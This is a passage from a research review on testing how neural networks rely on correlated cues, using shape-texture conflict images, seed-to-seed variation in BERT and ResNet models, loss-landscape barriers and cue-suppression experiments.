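The standard shape and texture images cannot be used to plot an influence curve because they do not include weaker versions of the same conflict. Kim and colleagues point out that style transfer was a practical choice and that other ways to build such a test are valid. A researcher could apply the elephant texture at a tenth of full strength, then at two tenths, and so on, or gradually morph a cat's outline into an elephant's. However, faint elephant skin over cat fur may look like two textures rather than one slightly less catlike texture. These measurements are easier to make with artificial data. Hermann and colleagues' test inputs already include slight and strong disagreements, but their score averages over all of them. Sorting the responses by the size of the disagreement would give an influence curve.

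A different approach is to edit inputs as little as possible. In language research, contrast sets consist of test examples that researchers have changed just enough to alter the correct answer. Image generators allow similar edits to photographs, such as replacing an animal's fur while leaving the background alone. But a small edit can still create a large conflict. Suppose that every positive review in the training data contains praise and ends with "5 stars", while every negative one contains criticism and ends with "1 star". Changing the 5 to a 1 in a positive review alters one character but makes the two cues disagree completely. Such edits keep the rest of the input natural, which rules out some other explanations for the network's response, but the combination of cues is as unfamiliar as before.

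### Why even tiny conflicts can mislead

Small conflicts are a reasonable test for people because human vision has always dealt with small disagreements between cues. But for a network trained on perfectly correlated cues, even the smallest conflict is outside the training distribution.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show how little the training data may constrain the response to such conflicts. Their simplest example is a bank that discriminates against women. Its model scores loan applicants by

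0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is on a similar scale. The gradient reveals the discrimination, since the slope for gender is nine times the slope for income. To hide this, the bank adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. Everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, so income and taxes are tied cues, and 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant. The bank can add any multiple of this expression to the score without changing a single decision:

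0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes)

The slopes are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so the model appears to decide on financial grounds. Small conflicts give the same false impression. Raising taxes by 0.002 without changing income lowers the score by 2, whereas switching the applicant's gender changes it by only 1.8. A smaller conflict would not help, because the slopes are the same however small the step.

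Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that real data lie on a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs. Photographs of cats, for example, are a tiny part of all the ways to colour a grid of pixels. The network's outputs on the surface determine its slopes along the surface, where moving leads from one realistic input to another, but not its slopes in directions that leave the surface. To build a second network with different slopes, Anders and colleagues add a term to the original function equal to the distance from the surface times whatever slope they want. This term is zero on the surface, so the outputs there stay the same. They do this for small patches of the surface and then blend the patches smoothly.

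If the surface has d dimensions and the whole space has D, the gradient can be manipulated to within an average squared error of d/D of any target, after rescaling. With 30 dimensions of variation in a space of 3,000, the error would be at most 0.01. The error is this small because almost all directions lead off the surface, and the gradient can be manipulated in those directions.

They also tested this on image networks, using gradient maps, which are supposed to show which pixels matter to a network. They trained new networks to copy the outputs of existing ones while producing gradient maps in the shape of the number 42. The manipulated maps closely resembled the 42 on all three image datasets, and the networks' accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percent.

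Their remedy keeps only the part of the gradient along the surface, which the outputs on real data do determine. This made the maps much harder to manipulate, but it cannot show which of two tied cues a network relied on. In the two-weight example, the surface is the line where x1 equals x2, and projecting the gradient onto that line gives each cue the average of the two weights. Because the weights add up to 1 in every network that fits the data, each cue always gets 0.5, whether the network mostly follows cue 1 or cue 2.

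### What ordinary training produces

The obvious reply is that ordinary training has no attacker, so a proof that networks could behave this way doesn't show that they usually do. Defenders of Shapley values can give the same reply to the attack on that method.

This addresses the worry about deception, but ordinary training can also leave the slopes undetermined. In the two-weight example, adding 0.6 × (x1 − x2) to the output of network B turns it into network A, and subtracting 0.4 × (x1 − x2) turns it into network C. The bank's change was of the same kind, but these differences came from gradient descent with different starting weights. Small conflicts do not help here, because a linear network has the same slopes everywhere, so a small conflict gives the same weights as a large one.

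Anders and colleagues think that something similar happens in ordinary deep networks. They describe the part of the gradient that leads off the surface as essentially random, and they found that removing it made the maps of unmanipulated networks less noisy too. But less noise does not prove that the removed part was entirely random, since it could also contain a consistent bias from the training procedure.

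The case for small conflicts is stronger when the cues in the training data are closely but not perfectly correlated. Shape and texture vary somewhat independently in real photographs, since the same cat can look sleek in one and fluffy in another. Training can therefore affect how the network responds to small mismatches, while a cat with elephant skin is still far outside anything it has seen. When the cues are perfectly correlated, testing with a small conflict avoids the errors that arise if a network behaves differently under strong conflict, but it cannot show whether the data or the training procedure produced the cue weights it measures.

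## Whether separately trained networks agree on conflict inputs

Researchers can check whether training determined a network's response to conflict inputs by retraining it with the same data, architecture and training method, changing only the random seed. If the new network does equally well on ordinary inputs but responds differently to conflict inputs, the data and method did not determine the response.

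Separately trained networks can disagree on a conflict input even though each relies on the cues to a definite degree. In the two-weight example, networks A and C were trained on the same data with the same method and gave opposite answers to the conflict input. Yet each has exact weights, so anyone can calculate how much its output changes when one cue changes. The disagreement shows that the data and method did not determine how much a network would rely on each cue.

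### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. This is a problem when the models behave differently on other data, because their ordinary test scores are too similar to justify choosing one over another.

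One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. Values of β = 0.4 and D = 5 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 0.3 and D = 10. But in the first case about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 30%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting started, just as the conflict response of the two-weight network depended on its starting weights.

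They then looked for the same problem in deep networks by retraining them with different seeds and testing them on unusual inputs. Fifty copies of ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard deviation was much smaller for some other changes, such as 0.3 points for altered brightness.

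Another of the case studies comes closer to a cue test than the pixelated photographs, which are unfamiliar but don't set two cues against each other. The team trained five copies of BERT, a language model, from different seeds, then fine-tuned (further trained) each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 networks did this about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and people's. To measure reliance on gender, the team checked how much closer each network rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". They repeated this for other professions and compared the results with the real percentage of women in each profession. The correlation was about 0.3 in some networks and 0.7 in others, and a network's accuracy on the task barely predicted where it fell in this range.

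A third case study used hospital records to predict kidney injury. The time of day when staff take a blood sample can help with the prediction, because they take samples at unusual hours from patients who need close monitoring. When the team shifted the recorded times and removed unrelated blood tests, the predictions of two networks that differed only in their seeds changed by very different amounts, so counterfactual reliance on timing varied with the seed. But a network trained without the time stamps predicted just as well on ordinary records, so historical reliance on them was about zero.

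### A hundred copies of BERT

The best-known demonstration of such variation uses a test that does set two cues against each other. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

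In the training data, a second sentence that shares all its words with the first usually follows from it. Word overlap and sentence structure therefore tend to give the same answer, though not always. The HANS test set contains pairs for which they give different answers. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" have the same words, but neither follows from the other.

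On ordinary sentence pairs, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swap subject and object, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The table gives accuracy for four types of pair in which word overlap misleads:

| First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
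| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The networks varied widely on the first three types but nearly always failed on the fourth. The same training can therefore produce varied responses to one type of conflict input and consistent responses to another. Even the best networks were far from reliable, so none of them simply followed sentence structure.

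HANS sentences are also shorter than those in the training set, and the two sentences in a pair share nearly all their words. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) reports that training sentences often have 20 or 30 words or word pieces, of which the pair shares only one or two. The networks might therefore differ only in how readily they answer "follows" to such odd pairs. But a network reluctant to give this answer should also have failed on the equally odd pairs in which the second sentence does follow, and no network scored below 93% on the pairs of that kind that test word overlap.

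McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit the training data equally well, and that which one a network reaches depends on small accidents of training. They guessed that networks would vary even more if their pretraining also differed. D'Amour and colleagues tested this with a larger version of BERT and found that the pretraining seed affected performance on HANS. The correlation between HANS accuracy and ordinary accuracy was only 0.07.

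Differences between seeds on ordinary data, by contrast, can be mostly noise. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 copies of a small image network. The best scored 1.4 points higher than the worst on the standard test images. But when Jordan split these images into two halves, the quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, so they were hardly better at the task. The differences between networks were more than noise when the test images came from a different distribution from the training images.

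Networks that are equally accurate can still give different answers, even on ordinary inputs. About 36% of Jordan's networks classified one test image correctly, and about 61% classified another correctly. D'Amour and colleagues compared pairs of their ResNet-50 networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The pairs disagreed on 51% of these photographs, but also on about 25% of ordinary photographs from the same categories. Dismissing conflict responses because they vary with the seed would therefore also mean dismissing many responses to ordinary photographs.

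### Separate regions of low loss

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found evidence that among McCoy and colleagues' networks, those that respond differently to conflict inputs also differ in some way that matters on ordinary inputs. If conflict responses were accidents of extrapolation, the networks might not differ in this way.

Their method treats each network as a point whose coordinates are its parameters. The height of the landscape at that point is the loss, a measure of the network's error on ordinary sentence pairs. To compare networks A and B, the researchers mix their parameters in varying proportions:

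θ_mix = α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from B to A. If the loss stays low all the way, the two networks lie in the same low region, or basin. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier is the largest value along the line of

L(θ_mix) − [α·L(θ_A) + (1 − α)·L(θ_B)]

where L is the loss.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five networks that did best on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads with the five that did worst. Barriers were low between networks in the same group and tended to be high between networks from different groups. The researchers then sorted the whole collection into two clusters using a related measure, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line. Although they calculated this measure using only ordinary sentence pairs, a network's position relative to the two clusters predicted its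 accuracy on HANS.

The clusters also differed in the kind of mistake their networks made. Networks in one cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Networks in the other did better on swapped subjects and objects, but they had a different shortcut. They were more likely to treat any complete clause of the first sentence as true, so they might infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

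More training would probably not have removed the difference. In a related task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, networks near the edge of the poorer cluster sometimes moved into the other cluster with further training, but those near its centre became more firmly part of it.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where inside the networks the difference arises. They joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and tested the result on ordinary sentence pairs. When the two networks behaved alike on HANS, joining them barely reduced accuracy at any layer. When they behaved differently, early joins also did little harm, but accuracy dropped sharply when the join came after about three-quarters of the layers. The networks seem to process sentences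 in much the same way until the last few layers.

This is good evidence for the defenders of conflict tests. The researchers measured the barriers and joined the layers using only ordinary sentences, so networks that respond differently to conflicts also differ in how they handle inputs like those in training. But neither measurement identifies the cue, so this doesn't prove that one group relied on word overlap to answer ordinary inputs correctly. Juneja and colleagues also report that ordinary accuracy differed somewhat between the clusters, and that the link with HANS was gradual, with networks near the boundary behaving more like those on the other side.

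The absence of a barrier also doesn't show that two networks rely on the same cue. Networks A and C in the two-weight example follow different cues, with weights of (1.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). All the weights on the line between them, such as the midpoint (0.6, 0.4), add up to 1 and fit the training data perfectly, so there is no barrier. Earlier studies found that separately trained image classifiers usually end up in a single basin once researchers match up their corresponding units, but those classifiers may still differ in whether they rely on shape or texture.

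### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to accept or reject strings of brackets. The two cues were whether a string had as many opening as closing brackets and whether the brackets were properly nested. These cues were perfectly tied in training, where every string passed both tests or failed both. The conflict inputs had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but bad nesting, such as "())(". All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings.

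The networks fell mostly into two groups on the conflict strings, one following counting and the other nesting. Among networks with two or three layers, the rule depended partly on the seed. The researchers could often predict the rule from ordinary strings alone. In some networks, the attention pattern (how much weight the network gives to each symbol) picked out the places where nesting would break down, and these networks usually followed nesting under conflict. This agrees with what Juneja and colleagues found in BERT, and here the cues were perfectly correlated.

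On conflict strings, a third group of networks accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. These networks cannot have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the strings they should reject. Li and colleagues think the networks learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on the kinds of string they were trained on, so it determined their answers again on conflict strings. All the networks in this group had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero. Critics of conflict tests fear that a network may do one thing in training and another under conflict, and these networks did so even though no attacker had built them.

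An experiment on the networks' components supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues forced every network to spread its attention evenly over all the symbols. This had large effects on how the networks handled conflict strings but lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by only 0.6% on average, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A component can therefore strongly affect behavior on conflict inputs while barely affecting accuracy on ordinary ones.

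These transformers were tiny, and larger models may vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that language models trained with different seeds gave to the same text. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply. All but the smallest then slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. The models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. If scale increases agreement most where training examples are plentiful, it may do so least on conflict inputs, which are absent from the training data.

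Large networks that are trained separately can still differ on unfamiliar data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes six versions of a speech recognition system built on a language model, each trained with a different seed. Their error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on new recordings from the training collection, but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. With a language model four times as large and three seeds, the figures were 0.06 and 2.66. The smaller spread on the second collection may partly reflect the smaller number of seeds. These results show that underspecification persists in larger systems, but they don't show how such systems would respond to conflict inputs, because the recordings don't set cues against each other.

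### The range of reliance among good models

Retraining with new seeds reveals only the networks that one procedure happens to produce. Fisher and colleagues ask how much any good model could rely on a cue. They define model class reliance as the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type that fit about equally well. A model f counts as fitting well enough if

E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε

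where L is the loss, E means the average, f_ref is a reference model with good performance, and ε is the extra error that the researcher is willing to tolerate. Fisher and colleagues call the set of such models a Rashomon set, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Model class reliance is then the range

[lowest reliance in the set, highest reliance in the set]

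If the low end of the range is well above zero, every good model relies on the cue. If the high end is close to zero, no good model relies on it much. The range depends on the data and the type of model, but not on the training method.

In the two-weight network with tied cues, if ε is zero, only perfect fits count, so w1 + w2 = 1. Reliance on a cue is the rise in squared error when that cue's value comes from a random example, which is 2·w1² for cue 1 and 2·w2² for cue 2.

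If both weights are between 0 and 1, reliance on cue 1 ranges from 0 at weights of (0, 1) to 2 at (1, 0), and reliance on cue 2 has the same range. Without that restriction, the minimum is still 0 but there is no maximum. For example, weights of (5, −4) give a reliance of 50 on cue 1 and 32 on cue 2, and weights of (100, −99) give 20,000 and 19,602.

| Reliance on | Weights between 0 and 1 | Any weights |
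|---|---|---|
| **Cue 1** | 0 to 2 | 0 upwards, with no limit |
| **Cue 2** | 0 to 2 | 0 upwards, with no limit |
| **Both cues together** | 2 | 2 |

The last row comes from replacing both cues with their values from another example. Half the time this reverses the output, which produces a squared error of 4, so the average squared error rises by 2 for every perfect fit. The training data therefore determine how much a network relies on the pair but place no limit on how it divides that reliance, so a perfect fit can ignore either cue but not both.

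The wide range for a single cue supports the critics' claim that the data leave reliance open.

Fisher and colleagues showed how to calculate the range of reliance on a cue among models that fit equally well. Their method covers some simpler types of model, and they describe the problem as unsolved for neural networks. Retraining a network with different seeds gives a lower bound on the range, which must be at least as wide as the largest difference in reliance between retrained networks that fit equally well. Even if all the retrained networks agree, the range could still be wide, because training may never reach solutions that rely on the cue to a different degree.

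### What agreement between seeds can show

One network's response to a conflict input describes that network. D'Amour and colleagues warn against treating such results as facts about an architecture or a training method unless researchers have tested several seeds. If many seeds agree, a researcher can reasonably expect the next network trained by the same procedure to respond the same way.

Separately trained networks share the same inductive bias, so they can agree on a response even when the training data don't require it. In the two-weight example, when cue 2 was three times as large as cue 1, every run that started from zero weights ended with a reliance on cue 1 of 0.02. Yet any reliance on cue 1 from 0 to 2 can fit the data perfectly, even with the weights restricted to between 0 and 1.

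All of Li and colleagues' one-layer transformers trained with weight decay followed the counting rule, whatever the seed. But many of their two- and three-layer transformers learned the nesting rule from the same data, so the agreement among the one-layer networks depended on their architecture, not just the data.

Changing the architecture as well as the seed is a stronger test than changing the seed alone. Scimeca and colleagues found that three kinds of network all preferred colour on the same drawings, so the preference did not depend on one design. The networks could still share a bias, for instance towards rules that need few parameters.

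Even complete agreement on conflict inputs would not show how the networks got their training answers. The transformers that classified conflict strings by their first symbol gave nearly identical responses, but none of them can have used that rule on ordinary strings.

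## Whether conflict results match what networks need on ordinary images

A suppression test weakens one cue in ordinary photographs and measures how much accuracy the network loses. Suppose ResNet-50 classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant because it recognises ordinary animals by their texture. It should then do badly on photographs with little texture but fairly well on those with little shape. Matching results would be good evidence that conflict responses reflect how the network recognises ordinary images. A mismatch would not prove the conflict test wrong, because a network can follow one cue under conflict and still recognise images without it, as network C did.

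### Weakening shape and texture separately

Burgert and colleagues distinguish preference from reliance. A network may follow texture in a conflict image because texture is more prominent there, not because it is more useful in ordinary photographs. It may also depend heavily on a cue that loses most conflicts. They argue that style transfer makes texture more prominent by spreading it over the background as well as the object. The human score may be too high because participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects.

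An older conflict test, in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018), kept the texture inside the object by filling 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The network VGG-19 gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's label for 23 of the 40 images. On the style-transfer images, the closely related VGG-16 had chosen texture in about 83% of the trials that counted. Forty images are few and the two sets differ in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if background texture inflates the preference for texture. The result also varied with the type of object, with VGG-19 favouring shape for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

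For their suppression test, Burgert and colleagues used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories, and chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. They made four altered versions of each. To weaken global shape, they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid of tiles and shuffled them, and to weaken local shape they used a 6-by-6 grid. To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly spares strong edges. For the fourth version, they removed the colour.

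Twenty people each saw only one version of each image, for a fifth of a second, and then chose a category from an alphabetical list or answered "not clear". The table shows the percentage of their normal accuracy that people and three networks kept. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

| Cue weakened | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
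| **Global shape** | 83 | 94 | 96 | 97 |
| **Local shape** | 28 | 62 | 76 | 76 |
| **Texture** | 80 | 87 | 95 | 98 |
| **Colour** | 92 | 95 | 98 | 100 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs mainly need local shape, meaning the contours of parts, and are not inherently biased towards texture. They counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category more than half of the probability. When they used the network's top answer instead, the basic ResNet-50's score on the 6-by-6 images rose from 28% to 36%, and the order of the cues stayed the same.

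The pattern also held on average across the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The network kept 62% of its accuracy after smoothing suppressed texture, and 24% after shuffling suppressed local shape. Shuffling did more harm than smoothing in 88% of the categories. The exceptions included zebras, spiders' webs and corn, which have distinctive patterns and which the network recognized with unusually little reliance on local shape. The smoothing filter can also reveal a need for texture, since it caused substantial losses in networks trained on aerial images.

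However, whether shape or texture seems to matter more depends on the size of the tiles. With nine tiles, shuffling hurt the basic ResNet-50's performance slightly less than smoothing did, but with 36 tiles, shuffling hurt it far more. The result therefore contradicts the original conflict test only if local shape counts as shape.

The textures in that test contained some local shape, such as the contours of packed bottles, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that the networks may have been responding to it. This fits another experiment by Baker and colleagues, who altered silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. Rearranging the parts reduced human accuracy to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the changes were small ones along the contour, people still recognized the objects easily, but the networks failed. A follow-up study, *Configural relations in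 humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, also reports that networks use local contour features but apparently have no access to global shape. If so, the original conflict test correctly showed that these networks largely ignore an object's overall outline, but "texture" was too narrow a name for what they use instead.

### Matching the damage

The accuracy a network loses when an operation suppresses a cue depends on both how much the network needs the cue and how much information the operation destroys. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue their operations left in ImageNet photographs. The bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, based on measures of fine detail, and 6-by-6 shuffling left about 18% of the shape, based on measures of edges. These percentages come from different measurements with no common scale, so they don't show that shuffling is the harsher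 operation.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem by shifting an image sideways by five pixels. The edge scores drop sharply, although the object is just as easy to recognise. The paper proposes a common scale, the Semantic Degradation Index, which measures how much an operation on the images makes the categories less distinct.

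To calculate it, they describe every image by the same large set of measurements, which record the amount of detail at different scales and positions. They then find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered photographs. The separation between categories is

J = spread between the category averages / spread within the categories

and the index is

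SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

For example, the index is 0.25 if an operation reduces J from 4 to 3, and 0 if it leaves the categories as distinct as before.

Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur, which also smooths edges, and weakened shape with grid distortion, which warps the image like a sheet of rubber. They varied the strength of both operations and compared accuracy at similar values of the index. All five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion, so by this test they depended more on texture.

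It would be natural to conclude that Burgert and colleagues had found a need for shape only because their shape operation did more damage. But Jiang and colleagues changed the operations as well as matching them. They dropped shuffling because it creates artificial borders between tiles and mixes pieces of the object with the background. They also report results for one setting of each new operation, without any matching:

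| Accuracy kept (%) | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | 64 | 72 |
| **ConvNeXt** | 64 | 75 |
| **EfficientNet** | 75 | 73 |
| **InceptionV3** | 67 | 70 |
| **MobileNetV4** | 71 | 72 |

Blur already did more harm in four of the five networks before matching, so matching changed the order only for EfficientNet. The new operations may therefore account for most of the reversal. The switch from shuffling to bending probably matters more than the switch from the bilateral filter to blur, because Burgert and colleagues also tried Gaussian blur, along with rotating the tiles in place, and found much the same pattern as with their main operations. To isolate the effect of matching, a researcher would have to measure the original shuffling and bilateral filter with the index and compare them at equal values.

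The index may overstate how much category information images have lost. Jiang and colleagues choose the best-separating combinations using the same 800 photographs on which they measure the original separation, and they allow up to 512 dimensions of variation. With so many dimensions and so few images, the original categories will tend to look more distinct than they are. Part of any rise in the index could then come from images moving away from their original positions, even if they have lost no information about the category. Bending an image moves its edges, so a bent image might score high on the index while the object remains easy to recognise. This would make networks look less dependent on shape than they are. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar results, and Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusions to the operations, networks, images and measurements they used.

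Even with a perfect index, matched suppression measures sensitivity to equal damage, whereas critics of the conflict test usually want to know how well the network would do without the cue. Suppose that shape carries most of the information about the category in ordinary photographs and texture carries little. A network could lose more accuracy per unit of texture information removed than per unit of shape information, yet lose less accuracy when all the texture is removed than when all the shape is.

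### Ranking networks and naming the dominant cue

A third suppression study supports the conflict test in one respect. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, tested 43 image classifiers and 23 networks that label every part of a scene. They made a shape version of each photograph using edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour along edges but hardly across them, so fur disappears and the outline stays. They made a texture version by dividing the photograph into 32 irregular cells and filling each with a random piece of the same photograph.

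Their shape score for a classifier is

S = (Q_S / s) / (Q_S / s + Q_T / t)

where Q_S and Q_T are its accuracy on the shape and texture versions, and s and t are the average accuracies of the whole group of classifiers on each. Across the 43 classifiers, the rank correlation between this score and the conflict test's shape bias was 0.905, where 1 would mean that both put the networks in exactly the same order.

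Rank correlation ignores where the midpoint lies, so two measures can agree closely on the order of the networks and still disagree about which cue matters more to each. Four of the classifiers show how this happens:

| | Accuracy, shape version | Accuracy, texture version | Shape score S | Shape bias under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| **Swin B** | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
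| **ConvNeXt L** | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| **CLIP ViT-L14** | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Both measures rank these networks in the same order, but 19 of the 43 classifiers, including Swin B and ConvNeXt L, fall on the shape side of 0.5 by one measure and on the texture side by the other. This happens because of the division by the group averages, which gives a network with average accuracy on both versions a score of exactly 0.5, whichever version it classifies more accurately. A score above 0.5 therefore means that a network is relatively better with shape than is typical of the group, which is possible even if every network in the group depends mainly on texture.

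The high correlation also depends on how the researchers shuffled the image. It fell to 0.268 with square tiles on a regular grid instead of irregular cells, and to −0.296 with diamond-shaped tiles. Heinert and colleagues compared several methods and present the high correlation as a point in favour of the irregular cells, so it is not fully independent support for the conflict test.

In the same study, shape bias on the conflict test had a rank correlation of 0.925 with accuracy on the shape version alone. This simpler figure is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on the choice of shuffling method. Networks that follow shape under conflict are thus usually the ones that best recognise objects without texture. Defenders of conflict tests need this kind of match, but it compares networks with one another and does not show which cue any one network needs more.

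Kim and colleagues found that conflict tests can mislead even when they are used only to compare networks. They tested ResNet-50 networks trained to withstand tiny malicious changes to their inputs. On the standard conflict test, these networks showed a significantly stronger shape preference than an ordinary ResNet-50. When shape and texture were shown in separate images, their preference did not differ significantly from the ordinary network's, and they did not use either cue more. Storing a network's parameters with less precision also raised its shape bias under conflict, although its responses to shape alone and to texture alone both fell. A network's shape bias can therefore rise because it has become worse at using texture, even if it has not become better at using shape.

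The suppression tests give inconsistent results for individual networks. In the study by Heinert and colleagues, ResNet-50 recognised 24% of the images without texture and 84% of the shuffled ones. The basic ResNet-50 in the study by Burgert and colleagues showed the reverse, keeping 80% of its accuracy without texture and 28% after 6-by-6 shuffling. Heinert and colleagues removed texture with 16,384 steps of diffusion, which probably removed much more detail than the bilateral filter Burgert and colleagues used. This could explain the difference on images without texture.

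It cannot explain the difference on shuffled images. Both teams also tried a regular 8-by-8 grid. The ready-made ResNet-50 used by Heinert and colleagues recognised 76% of those images, while the one Burgert and colleagues trained with a basic recipe kept only 7% of its normal accuracy. Training may explain part of this gap, since the modern recipe raised the 7% to 34%. Differences in scoring may also contribute. As with conflict tests, a result from one trained network may not hold for its whole architecture.

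Heinert and colleagues also wanted to predict which networks would cope with corrupted images, such as those with low contrast, blur or added noise. For this they used a second score,

R = (Q_S + Q_T) / (2 · Q_O)

where Q_O is accuracy on the original photographs. Its rank correlation with accuracy on corrupted images was 0.951, compared with 0.793 for the conflict test's shape bias and 0.707 for their own shape score. This makes R a useful predictor, but not a better measure of reliance. It is an average of accuracy on two kinds of damaged image, so one would expect it to predict accuracy on other kinds. Because it adds the two accuracies together, it also gives no information about which cue a network needs more. For the networks that label parts of a scene, the shape score was the better predictor of the two.

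### Suppressed images are unfamiliar too

ImageNet contains no shuffled photographs, so the main objection to conflict tests also applies to suppression tests. A network may fail on a shuffled image because shuffling removes the shape it needs, or because the borders between tiles create edges that were absent from its training images.

Burgert and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They shuffled an image, copied the thin strips along the borders of the tiles, and laid the strips over the original photograph. The result has the artificial lines, but everything else stays in place. These are the percentages of normal accuracy that the networks kept with an 8-by-8 grid:

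| | Lines only | Full shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50, basic training** | 54 | 7 |
| **ResNet-50, modern training** | 55 | 34 |
| **ConvNeXtV2** | 91 | 35 |

Full shuffling reduced accuracy more than the lines did in every case, so Burgert and colleagues correctly conclude that the lines alone do not explain the results. But the lines reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by almost half without moving any part of the object. They also interrupt some real contours, so a little of this loss may come from damage to shape. The basic ResNet-50 probably does depend strongly on local shape, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence is clearer for ConvNeXtV2, which lost very little accuracy when the lines were added but most of it when the tiles were moved.

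Weakening a cue gradually also limits the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary photo collections include pictures that are slightly out of focus or have little colour, so mild smoothing or fading keeps an image close to the training data. If accuracy starts to fall while the change is still slight, unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation. This works better for texture than for shape, since even a 2-by-2 shuffle produces a picture that no camera would take. Grid distortion has an advantage over shuffling because it can be as mild as the researcher likes.

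Researchers can also include the altered images in training, as Hase and colleagues did with incomplete texts. This suits suppression tests better than conflict tests, because a blurred image of an elephant still has a correct label. But training on blurred images may teach the network to depend less on texture, so the results would no longer apply to the original network.

Training on altered images may have affected the results. Burgert and colleagues note that modern training often alters images in ways that resemble the suppression operations, for example by blanking out a patch. The modern ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy after 6-by-6 shuffling, compared with 28% for the basic ResNet-50. The modern network may depend less on local shape, or its training may have better prepared it for altered images.

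### Photographs in which the cues disagree

Naturally occurring conflicts would avoid the artefacts of editing. Examples include hairless cats, as well as toys, statues and ornaments, which have the shape of one thing and the surface of another.

Baker and colleagues used unedited photographs of 20 real glass figurines, half animals and half manufactured objects. People recognised them easily, but neither AlexNet nor VGG-19 ranked the correct label first for any of them. VGG-19 ranked it in the top five for two, a shark and a grand piano, but failed on five other photographs of glass pianos. Many of the wrong answers were things made of glass or metal, such as a water jug or a goblet, which suggests that the surface influenced the networks. Others, such as "web site" for a goose, matched neither the object's shape nor its surface.

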